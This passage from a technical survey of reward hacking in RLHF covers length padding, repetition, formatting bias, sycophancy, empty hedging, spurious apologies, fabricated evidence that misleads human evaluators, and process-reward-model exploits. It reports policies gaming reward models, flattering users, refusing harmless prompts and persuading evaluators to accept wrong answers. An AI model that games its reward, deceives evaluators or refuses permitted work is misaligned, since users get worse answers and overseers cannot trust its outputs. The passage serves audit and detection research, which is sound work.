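If the policy used for the search must be smaller than the planned one, a model from the same family, with the same fine-tuning and the same tendency to reason first or answer directly, is probably a better substitute than a full-sized model from another family. No published experiment seems to have tested this choice directly. It is a reasonable guess given the similar curves at three sizes within one family and the large differences between models of similar size in *Countdown-Code*, but Zhao and colleagues saw different formats at two sizes, which is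 a reason not to rely on it completely.

Failing to find an exploit with a small policy is much weaker evidence than finding one. Testing several small sizes helps if an exploit becomes gradually more common with size, but Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating such trends would miss a phase transition. Best-of-n with the full-sized starting policy takes little extra compute and can find exploits that the small policy isn't skilled enough to write. A researcher with money for one full-sized training run should compare its exploits with those from the small runs at similar levels of proxy reward. Any exploit that appears only in the large run shows that the small policy was not an adequate substitute for auditing that reward model.

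## Length, repetition and formatting exploits

Padding, repeated phrases and bold type are easy to produce and easy to count automatically, which may partly explain why researchers report these exploits so often.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) show answers that policies gave before and after PPO. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the policy at first answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it wrote a long paragraph about muscle control, discomfort, safety, habit and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of "choice and comfort". Every sentence is fluent and more or less on topic, but the paragraph adds little to the short answer.

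Longer answers aren't always worse, though. Before training, the policy answered a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate by choosing paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added a paragraph about the other options.

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies in three settings. WebGPT has general questions with human labels, Stack has technical questions with labels based on upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies. PPO raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. These were ordinary runs of 150 to 200 steps with a KL penalty, so a policy can learn to write longer responses well before a diagnostic run would end.

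The preference data explain only part of this, because the labels favor longer answers fairly weakly. Always picking the longer answer would match the labels on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores had average correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when labelers had chosen the shorter one. Length was probably an easy feature to learn from data from which the model otherwise learned very little.

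Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack. On WebGPT, accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

A reward model trained on different judgments may not favor longer answers. Singhal and colleagues also trained one on harmlessness comparisons, and its scores correlated at about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless. PPO against it didn't lengthen the answers, although they eventually began to look strange in other ways.

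### Comparing scores within length bands

Longer answers may score higher for reasons other than their length. A simple check is to sort both policies' responses into length bands and compare the scores within each band. The numbers in this table are invented, and each policy contributes the same number of responses.

| Length in tokens (invented data) | Reference policy, share | Reference policy, mean score | Optimized policy, share | Optimized policy, mean score | Gain within band |
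|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 50% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100–199 | 40% | 0.8 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 200–299 | 10% | 1.4 | 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| All | 100% | 0.56 | 100% | 1.17 | |

The average score rises by 0.61. To find how much of that remains at equal length, we weight each band's gain by its share of all the responses, which is 30%, 35% and 35%:

0.30 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.0 = 0.10

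About 16% of the gain came from higher scores at a given length, and the rest came from a shift toward longer responses, which already scored higher.

Singhal and colleagues did this with bands of 20 tokens. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The figure for Stack may be high because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length cap, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

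The method needs both policies to write answers of similar length, and on WebGPT and Stack they rarely did. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with policies trained with three times the KL penalty, whose answers stayed closer to the original lengths. The shares were 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

Longer answers may score higher because they contain more information, so a small gain within bands doesn't prove that the extra text is padding. To check, the researcher can fill in the same table with gold reward. If longer bands have higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, padding is the more likely explanation.

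### How much the extra length is worth

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is 1 when an output has the target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, and falls as the output gets shorter or longer. Language models standing in for human labelers preferred the policy trained on this reward to the starting policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack, the rates were 59% for the length reward and 58% for ordinary PPO, and on RLCD they were 64% and 63%.

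RLHF may have achieved little beyond making answers longer, although the judges may share the length bias. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence of such bias from AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. Controlling for length raised the benchmark's agreement with a human-voted leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length alone can't explain the result either. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT policy, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on the length formula won 56% with an average of only 118 tokens. When trained without a KL penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler and led the policy to write more descriptive answers. If so, training on the length-only reward was not purely a test of length.

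Beigi and colleagues measured quality with ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap metric mentioned earlier, rather than with a judge. In their length experiment, PPO raised the average response from 148 to 347 tokens, while ROUGE-L rose only from 21.4 to 23.1. With a KL penalty, responses averaged 268 tokens and scored 22.8, only about 0.3 points lower. A policy trained with their exploit detector averaged just 162 tokens and scored 24.1.

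This is good evidence that most of the added text did not improve the measured quality. Useful information doesn't raise the ROUGE-L score if the reference text leaves it out, but the answers would need to contain a lot of such information to justify being more than twice as long.

### Repetition within a response and across prompts

A policy can get stuck in a loop, repeating the same words within one response, as in Ziegler and colleagues' "easily easily easily". Policies can also repeat whole points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques with a reward for matching human ones. Late in a long run, it wrote the same critique again and again. The reward for matching kept rising while a separate reward for outcomes fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

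Ordinary language models seldom repeat the same sentence over and over, so few preference comparisons teach a reward model that the fifth copy of a good sentence is worthless. If warm words or relevant points raise the score, each copy may raise it a little more, even though the preference data probably don't directly reward repetition itself.

Repetition is also an easy way to make a response longer. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a rule gave extra reward for longer reasoning about charts, and some policies padded their reasoning with newlines or other repeated characters. That reward was a fixed rule, but a learned preference for length could lead to the same padding.

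A policy can also give much the same response to every prompt, even if no single response is repetitive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very highly, and the policy's text drifted toward one on every prompt tested. Those prompts all came from a fiction dataset, so the case doesn't show how the policy would have responded to a programming question, for example.

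Labelers can't easily catch this because they compare two answers to one prompt. A stock phrase that seems charming there may win the comparison, and the label doesn't reflect that the policy used the same phrase on the last thousand prompts. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic metrics that score one output at a time.

Giving the same answer every time to the same prompt is much weaker evidence of an exploit than giving the same answer to unrelated prompts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward is enough to make responses homogeneous. The closed-form optimum also concentrates on the highest-scoring response when β is very small, even if the reward model is perfect. But a perfect reward model wouldn't give its top score to the same paragraph for a question about eggs and a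 question about elections.

Loops are easy to measure with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

repetition = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

The text "it is safe and it is safe and it is safe" has nine three-word runs, of which four are distinct, so its repetition is 1 − 4/9, or 56%. Long texts repeat more n-grams than short ones, so it's better to compare passages of equal length, such as every block of 200 words. It's also better to check the end of each response as well as the beginning, since loops often start late.

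Decoding settings can hide loops too. Singhal and colleagues sampled outputs with a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. This setting is a common default, but a researcher looking for loops should turn it off.

To detect stock responses, the researcher measures how similar the policy's answers to different prompts are and compares the result with the reference policy's. Suppose a policy answers every prompt with the same well-written paragraph about weddings. Its repetition within responses may be close to zero, while its similarity across prompts is 100%. A policy that repeats a single word throughout each response, but a different word for each prompt, would have high repetition and low similarity, so the researcher needs both measures.

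Templates are harder to detect because the policy changes the topic words each time. Counting how many prompts receive the same opening or closing phrase can help. The policy's internal activations can also reveal a shared pattern. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared these activations across prompts and used the similarities to identify a policy that kept using one kind of stock phrase.

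### Lists, bold type and emojis

A formatting exploit changes how an answer looks without improving its content. The policy might split one simple sentence into five bullet points, put every other phrase in bold or start each line with an emoji.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found formatting biases in several preference datasets. Human voters and GPT-4 both favored responses with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, but the human voters didn't. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels may therefore learn preferences that people don't have.

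To measure the bias directly, Zhang and colleagues took responses with a given feature, removed that feature, and had each model compare the two versions. They made 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
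| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias, a debiased version of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

The differences matter for an audit because emojis, for example, would be a promising exploit against Skywork-Critic but would usually lower the score from FsfairX. OffsetBias was an attempt to remove several biases from FsfairX, though not formatting biases specifically. Afterward, the preference for bold type was weaker and the preference for lists was stronger.

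Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 comparisons and removed responses with the feature they were studying. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose the bold version of a response 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%. Adding roughly 500 pairs (0.7%) in which the formatted version always won raised the figure to 88% for bold type and, in a separate test, to 77.5% for lists. When a feature is rare in the data, a few hundred consistent examples can have this effect because almost no other examples contradict them.

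Policies trained against these reward models used the favored formatting more often. With DPO on a fixed set of responses, bold type and lists became more common even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with a policy that used little formatting and a reward model with both biases planted. PPO and a version of DPO that collected new responses in rounds both increased formatting more than ordinary DPO did. The first round of this DPO variant, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO with 60,000.

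Formatting can become an exploit because some of it does help readers. Putting a medicine's maximum dose in bold makes it easier to find, but not if the whole answer is bold. Suppose that putting k phrases in bold adds k − k²/6 to an answer's true quality. Three bold phrases then improve the answer most, and more than six make it worse than having none. If the training answers have between zero and three bold phrases, the best straight line through their true values is 0.17 + 0.5k, which is reasonably accurate over that range. At 12 bold phrases, the line gives +6.2 while the true value is −12.

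Real reward models aren't linear, but they have the same problem if their training data contain few examples of excessive formatting. The researcher can look for this problem by plotting proxy and gold reward against the number of bold phrases, list items or emojis. A count is more useful than a yes-or-no label because the whole exploit may be an increase from one list to five, which a yes-or-no label would miss.

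### Runs against newer reward models

Length exploits persist. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 policies against Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

Its benchmark scores also rose, but the 4-billion-parameter policy had mixed results. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 as its responses doubled in length. On AlpacaEval, its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks as the gold measure could have concluded that the policy had improved or that it had got worse, depending on the benchmark.

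Li and colleagues also trained a version with the reward scaled down for longer responses. The 4-billion-parameter policy then scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard with 1,377 tokens instead of 2,374, so the extra length was evidently not necessary for a high score.

However, when Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the same reward model's scores, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy wrote shorter responses but became less accurate on open-ended questions.

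Some newer reward models may instead favor short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs of overcorrection in models trained to have no length bias. Policies can also collapse toward short answers. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a basic GRPO run meant to reduce sycophancy produced shorter and shorter completions while its KL divergence climbed, and the researchers stabilized it by setting a minimum length. Drops in length are therefore worth tracking as well as increases.

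Repetition also persists, though the measured increase can be small. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on rubric scores raised its n-gram repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. The project's own training method lowered the score to 7.52, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make text more repetitive. Some stories from the more repetitive policy also contained stray symbols mid-sentence, which an n-gram measure could easily miss.

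There is much less recent evidence on formatting exploits. Wang and colleagues' format exploit came from a bonus they had added themselves. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* used an ordinary reward model, but it mainly compared two kinds of policy and found that the one that reasoned first used fewer bulleted lists. It is unclear whether bold type and emojis still come to dominate responses in long runs against current reward models.

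## Flattery, hedging, apology and false confidence

A program can count tokens and bold phrases, but a person or a judge has to read the response to detect flattery, empty hedging, needless apology or false confidence. Counting can't show, for example, whether an answer agrees with the user because the user is right. The reader usually also needs information from outside the response, such as the correct answer or what the user said earlier. These exploits are easy to excuse too, because each resembles a virtue such as tact or caution.

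### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with something false. For example, suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks how far it is from Melbourne. A sycophantic answer praises the user's interest in geography and gives the distance "to the capital" without correcting the mistake.

One way to measure sycophancy is to change only what the user claims to believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants to comment on an argument that the user really liked in one version of the prompt and really disliked in another. They measured feedback sycophancy by how much more often the first version than the second produced warmer feedback than a neutral prompt did. They also measured answer sycophancy, the change in accuracy when a user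 tentatively suggests an answer, and mimicry sycophancy, in which the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and the assistant fails if it repeats the error without correcting it.

To see whether labelers encourage this behavior, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the labeler's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped a response win, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

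That is a small bias, but optimization can amplify it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24 points. If a reward model learns that lead, the closed-form optimum at β = 0.1 makes an agreeing response about 11 times more likely relative to an otherwise equal one that doesn't agree.

Sharma and colleagues then measured sycophancy under two kinds of optimization. The first was best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32, using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The second was the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant, which had a different reward model.

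| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-n, Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No fall reported | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose in both training runs, possibly because feedback on an argument has no clear right answer. If a reward model adds 1 point for agreeing with the user and 1.5 points for being correct, correcting a user's wrong answer earns 0.5 points more than agreeing with it, so optimization reduces sycophancy even though the reward model is biased. When the user asks for an opinion, there is no correctness bonus to outweigh the bonus for agreement. This doesn't explain why answer and mimicry sycophancy changed differently in the two runs, which also had different starting policies.

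A falling rate of sycophancy doesn't show that the reward model is unbiased. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by adding a short exchange to the start of the conversation before scoring a response. In the exchange, the user asks for honesty and the assistant agrees to provide it. Best-of-n with these scores gave consistently less sycophantic responses than best-of-n with the ordinary scores. The weights and the available responses were the same, so the ordinary scores must have ranked some less sycophantic responses below more sycophantic ones. An auditor can repeat this test without any training, using any reward model that reads the whole conversation.

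They also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive defense of the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the defense 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably overstates the bias toward agreement, because the reward model may have been favoring length and polish. Each defense was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, while the bare corrections gave no details.

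In a further test, a policy told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception. A selector that always prefers truthful responses still picked a sycophantic one for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, because no truthful one was available. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic response for about 75% of these misconceptions. It therefore picked a truthful response in only about a third of the cases where one was available.

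Some sycophancy exists before any optimization against a reward model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each major stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The developers had used DPO and a similar method, so these results don't show how much sycophancy a long run against a frozen reward model would add. They do show why an audit needs the reference policy's rate. One of the models, Tülu 3, sided with users' stated opinions 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% afterward, so an auditor who saw only the second number would attribute far too much of the sycophancy to preference training.

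### When sycophancy and helpfulness rise together

Beigi and colleagues reported the largest increase in sycophancy. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against a reward model based on Anthropic's comparisons, then tested whether the trained model kept its correct answers when users disagreed. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 72.4%, while its measured helpfulness rose from 41.3 to 76.8.

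That combination makes the exploit easy to miss, because anyone tracking helpfulness would think the run had gone very well. Users rarely dispute a correct answer in an ordinary set of test prompts. If they do so in 5% of prompts, the extra capitulation spoils about 1.8% of all responses (0.05 × 36.2), and a gain of 35 points elsewhere far outweighs that loss. Some of the sycophancy may also have raised the helpfulness score. The paper doesn't explain how helpfulness was scored, but a judge or labeler may well rate a warm, accommodating reply as helpful, particularly without knowing the correct answer. The decline did show in a separate measure of factual accuracy, for which GPT-4 had the correct answers.

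Sycophancy wasn't necessary for a high helpfulness score. When Beigi and colleagues reduced the reward for responses that their exploit detector flagged, the policy scored 77.2 on helpfulness with a sycophancy rate of 38.4%. With a KL penalty instead, helpfulness was lower, at 68.2, and sycophancy was higher, at 58.3%.

Flattery and padding may be partly the same exploit. In a plot of the reward model's internal activations, sycophantic and overlong responses occupied nearly the same region, while cheating on programming tests formed a separate cluster. A detector trained only on sycophancy found length exploits almost as well as one trained on length exploits. An auditor who finds more flattery should therefore compare responses of similar length before concluding that flattery itself raises the reward.

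Reading the responses helps to detect exploits that can't be identified from the score. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 known exploits of several kinds, all with high proxy rewards. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, rated how genuine each response seemed, and its ratings averaged 0.78 and 0.34. However, the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits from trained policies, so GPT-4's ratings may partly reflect a difference in style.

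### Useful and empty hedging

To hedge is to qualify a claim in a way that expresses doubt. Here are two answers to someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets:

- "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood pressure drugs. Tell a pharmacist which tablets you take, and they can check."
- "This may or may not be suitable, as everyone is different and many factors are involved. Please consult a qualified professional."

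Both answers are cautious and refer the user to an expert. The first also identifies the risk and the information that would settle the question. The second could be given in reply to almost any medical question and, with a word or two changed, most legal ones. Caution is useful when it is specific to the question and helps the user decide what to do.

Whether hedges are informative can be measured on questions with known answers. For example, a policy might answer 100 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly, and hedge on 20 of the correct answers and 60 of the incorrect ones. Its hedged answers are then wrong 75% of the time and its unhedged answers 33% of the time. If the policy hedges on 90 answers of each kind after optimization, both hedged and unhedged answers are wrong half the time, and a user can no longer use the hedges to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong. Counting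 words such as "may" and "possibly" would detect the increase in hedging but miss this loss of information.

Refusals need a similar comparison. A policy that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is doing what its developers want. If it also refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, it is probably reacting to the word "kill". Harmless prompts that contain alarming words are therefore useful for finding empty refusals.

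Vague answers probably do well with labelers because they are hard to prove wrong. The way developers collect data can also favor them, as happened with early policies from Bai and colleagues that kept recommending therapy. That is still the best evidence from an actual run. More recent evidence concerns reward models rather than policies. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred responses contained more hedging. After training, its preferences had a correlation of 0.26 with the difference in hedging, compared with 0.07 for the original model. The preferred responses in the training pairs were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so the model could have learned from those features as well as from the hedging.

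A correlation of 0.26 is modest, and it doesn't show that a policy would learn to exploit hedging. In recent runs, nobody seems to have measured separately how much useful hedging and empty hedging increase as the policy drifts.

### Apologies and goodbyes

An apology is an exploit when the policy has nothing to apologize for. For example, a policy asked to convert five miles to kilometers might begin, "I sincerely apologize for any confusion my earlier reply may have caused," when there was no earlier reply. In preference data, apologies probably often accompany corrected mistakes and polite refusals, which labelers have good reason to choose. A reward model could therefore learn to reward the apology itself.

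*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports a 2026 case in which the reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy learned to apologize repeatedly for more reward, until training collapsed. The account is a single captioned diagram, which is decent evidence that the exploit can occur but gives almost no indication of how common it is or how far a policy must drift to find it.

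The paper also doesn't explain how apologizing led to the collapse. Plausibly, the apologies removed the useful differences between scores. Once every response to a prompt contains an apology, the bonus for apologizing no longer separates their scores, and GRPO's rescaling would magnify whatever small differences remain. The paper reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a group's responses late in training, but it doesn't connect this to the apologies.

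Searching for "sorry" will find a policy that apologizes on every prompt, but in longer conversations some apologies are deserved. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Four of the five assistants they tested, all but GPT-4, admitted mistakes on the vast majority of questions. These assistants were already fully trained, so the test doesn't show how much of the behavior came from optimization. A researcher could measure that by running the test at each checkpoint and counting apologies for correct and incorrect answers separately.

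Other polite phrases can become exploits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes policies trained partly on a reward model that predicted whether a user would respond to a message with a heart. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate optimization and to 2.8% with stronger optimization. In some conversations, the most strongly optimized policy said goodbye at every turn. The optimized policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

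The training data explain this well. Users tended to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. This is a clear example of causal Goodhart, because saying goodbye was associated with user satisfaction but didn't cause it. The rate of messages with "bye" almost quadrupled, but it rose by only about two percentage points, which many onset thresholds would miss.

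### Confident errors

A response shows false confidence when it states a claim with more certainty than the evidence supports. It might say that a bridge opened in 1931 and that the city archive records its first toll on March 4 of that year, even though the bridge opened in 1937 and the archive doesn't exist. Most labelers couldn't quickly check this, and the precise date makes the claim sound researched. In some versions of the regression by Sharma and colleagues, an assertive tone predicted labelers' choices better than agreement with the user did.

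The best evidence that optimization makes errors more convincing comes from an experiment with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One run used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another used one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. A third run trained a different policy to write programs, using the two simplest tests for each problem as the source of reward rather than a learned reward model, because Wen and colleagues had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

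They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from the optimized policies. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program. The table's last column covers only questions that both the starting and optimized policies got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
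|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors on the optimized policy's outputs, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. PPO itself doesn't explain it either, because policies trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

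Unlike most studies of reward models, this experiment tests the judgment of human evaluators. If Wen and colleagues had used the evaluators' approval as the gold reward, all three runs would have looked successful. They could tell otherwise only because the questions had answers from people who had worked without a time limit, and the programs had about 34 tests each.

The evaluators had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They therefore had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. More careful readers would probably have caught more errors, so the exact rates are a poor guide to expert review. They are more relevant to preference data, which people also often label quickly.

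Both the starting and optimized policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer, about the economics of open-access publishing, the optimized policy made up a quotation full of dollar figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The optimized policy also argued more consistently for wrong answers, while the starting policy sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through. A researcher who only counted fabrications might therefore see little change, even as the fabrications became more persuasive.

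The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. Evaluators resorted to writing their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the optimized policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, but only the optimized policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote. The policy exploited a fixed rule rather than a reward model, but a reward model trained on such evaluators' verdicts would presumably have the same weakness.

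Inspecting the policy's internal activations didn't help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe (a small classifier that reads these activations) that had recognized flawed code almost perfectly when the code came from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than guessing on their own policies.

### How hedging and overconfidence can both earn reward

Vagueness and false certainty can both be exploits, and the simplest explanation is that they exploit different reward models. A model trained mostly on safety comparisons may give extra reward for caution, while one trained on votes for general answers may favor confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue, mainly from earlier papers, that reward models often treat stated confidence as a sign of quality and penalize correct answers that hedge. An audit of one reward model could therefore find too much hedging and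 an audit of another too little, and both could be correct.

A single reward model can also favor both hedging and false confidence, on different prompts. Labelers may prefer a cautious answer about chest pain and a direct one about the date of a battle. If the reward model overgeneralizes these preferences, a policy can get more reward by hedging on every medical question, even ones it can answer well, and never hedging on history questions, even when it is guessing.

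The average hedging rate could stay the same throughout training. For example, if half the prompts are medical and half are historical, a policy that hedged on 40% of each before training might afterward hedge on 75% of the medical prompts and 5% of the historical ones, which still averages 40%. To find both exploits, a researcher has to separate the prompts by topic, then check how often the policy hedges when it is right and how often it sounds certain when it is wrong.

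## Exploits of reward models that grade reasoning

Mathematics is a cleaner test than flattery or false confidence because a short program can compare the policy's final answer with the known correct one. Gold reward is then accuracy, the share of problems the policy answers correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. The check takes almost no compute to run at every checkpoint, and it has no learned biases in common with the reward model.

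Developers train models to grade reasoning because they can't always rely on the accuracy of the final answer as a reward. A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning or come after pages of repetition. Many problems also have no checked answer, and a single verdict on a long solution doesn't show which step went wrong.

### How step scores become a reward

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the researcher must choose how to combine the scores. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three rules, which take the minimum, the last score or the average. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) study a fourth, the sum, the usual choice in reinforcement learning. The table applies all four rules to invented responses, with each step scored from 0 to 1 for correctness.

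| Response | Step scores (invented) | Minimum | Last | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Wrong solution with a polished ending | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| Wrong solution after 16 trivial steps | sixteen at 0.9, then 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 14.9 |
| Opening sentence and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

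Under the last-step rule, the wrong solution with a polished ending scores higher than the correct one. Padded solutions score higher under both the average and the sum. The opening sentence on its own wins under every rule except the sum, because it contains no errors.

A response that consists of only an opening sentence would do much worse if the step scores estimated the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, as they do in some process reward models. On a hard problem, that chance is still low after one sentence. An auditor therefore needs to know what a step score is supposed to measure as well as how the training code combines the scores.

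### Two graders and two exploits

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2024 problems in separate runs against two frozen process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success at each step, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first error, so they used the lowest score it gave any step.

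Against the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, about one of that year's 30 problems. The policy learned to write elaborate solutions that read like competent mathematics but were wrong. According to a rewording test, style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

The Qwen model was the grader in the run mentioned earlier, where the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps as accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to respond to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

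Minimum-step scoring rewards stopping after an opening sentence because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each step of a genuine attempt independently has a 90% chance of scoring above 0.9, a ten-step solution has only a 35% chance of keeping every step above 0.9. An opening sentence makes no mathematical claim, so the reward model has no error to penalize, and the policy does best by stopping there.

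The same rule did resist a different attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues inserted optimized strings of tokens into flawed solutions, because the extra text couldn't make up for the worst step. But a policy can still get around the rule by leaving out bad steps.

The policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so the experiment is better evidence that reward can rise without accuracy rising than that optimization destroys accuracy. With so few correct solutions to reinforce, exploits may have been the only easy way to raise the reward. The two graders also differ in size and training, so comparing the runs can't show how much the combining rule contributed.

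### Changing only the rule

Cheng and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the rule for assigning credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on human labels of individual steps, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before this training. One version credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, while the other based credit almost entirely on the lowest score.

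The run with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to about 30%. In the run that used the minimum score, accuracy rose to 49.3% at the best checkpoint, and the policy began to exploit the grader only at step 270.

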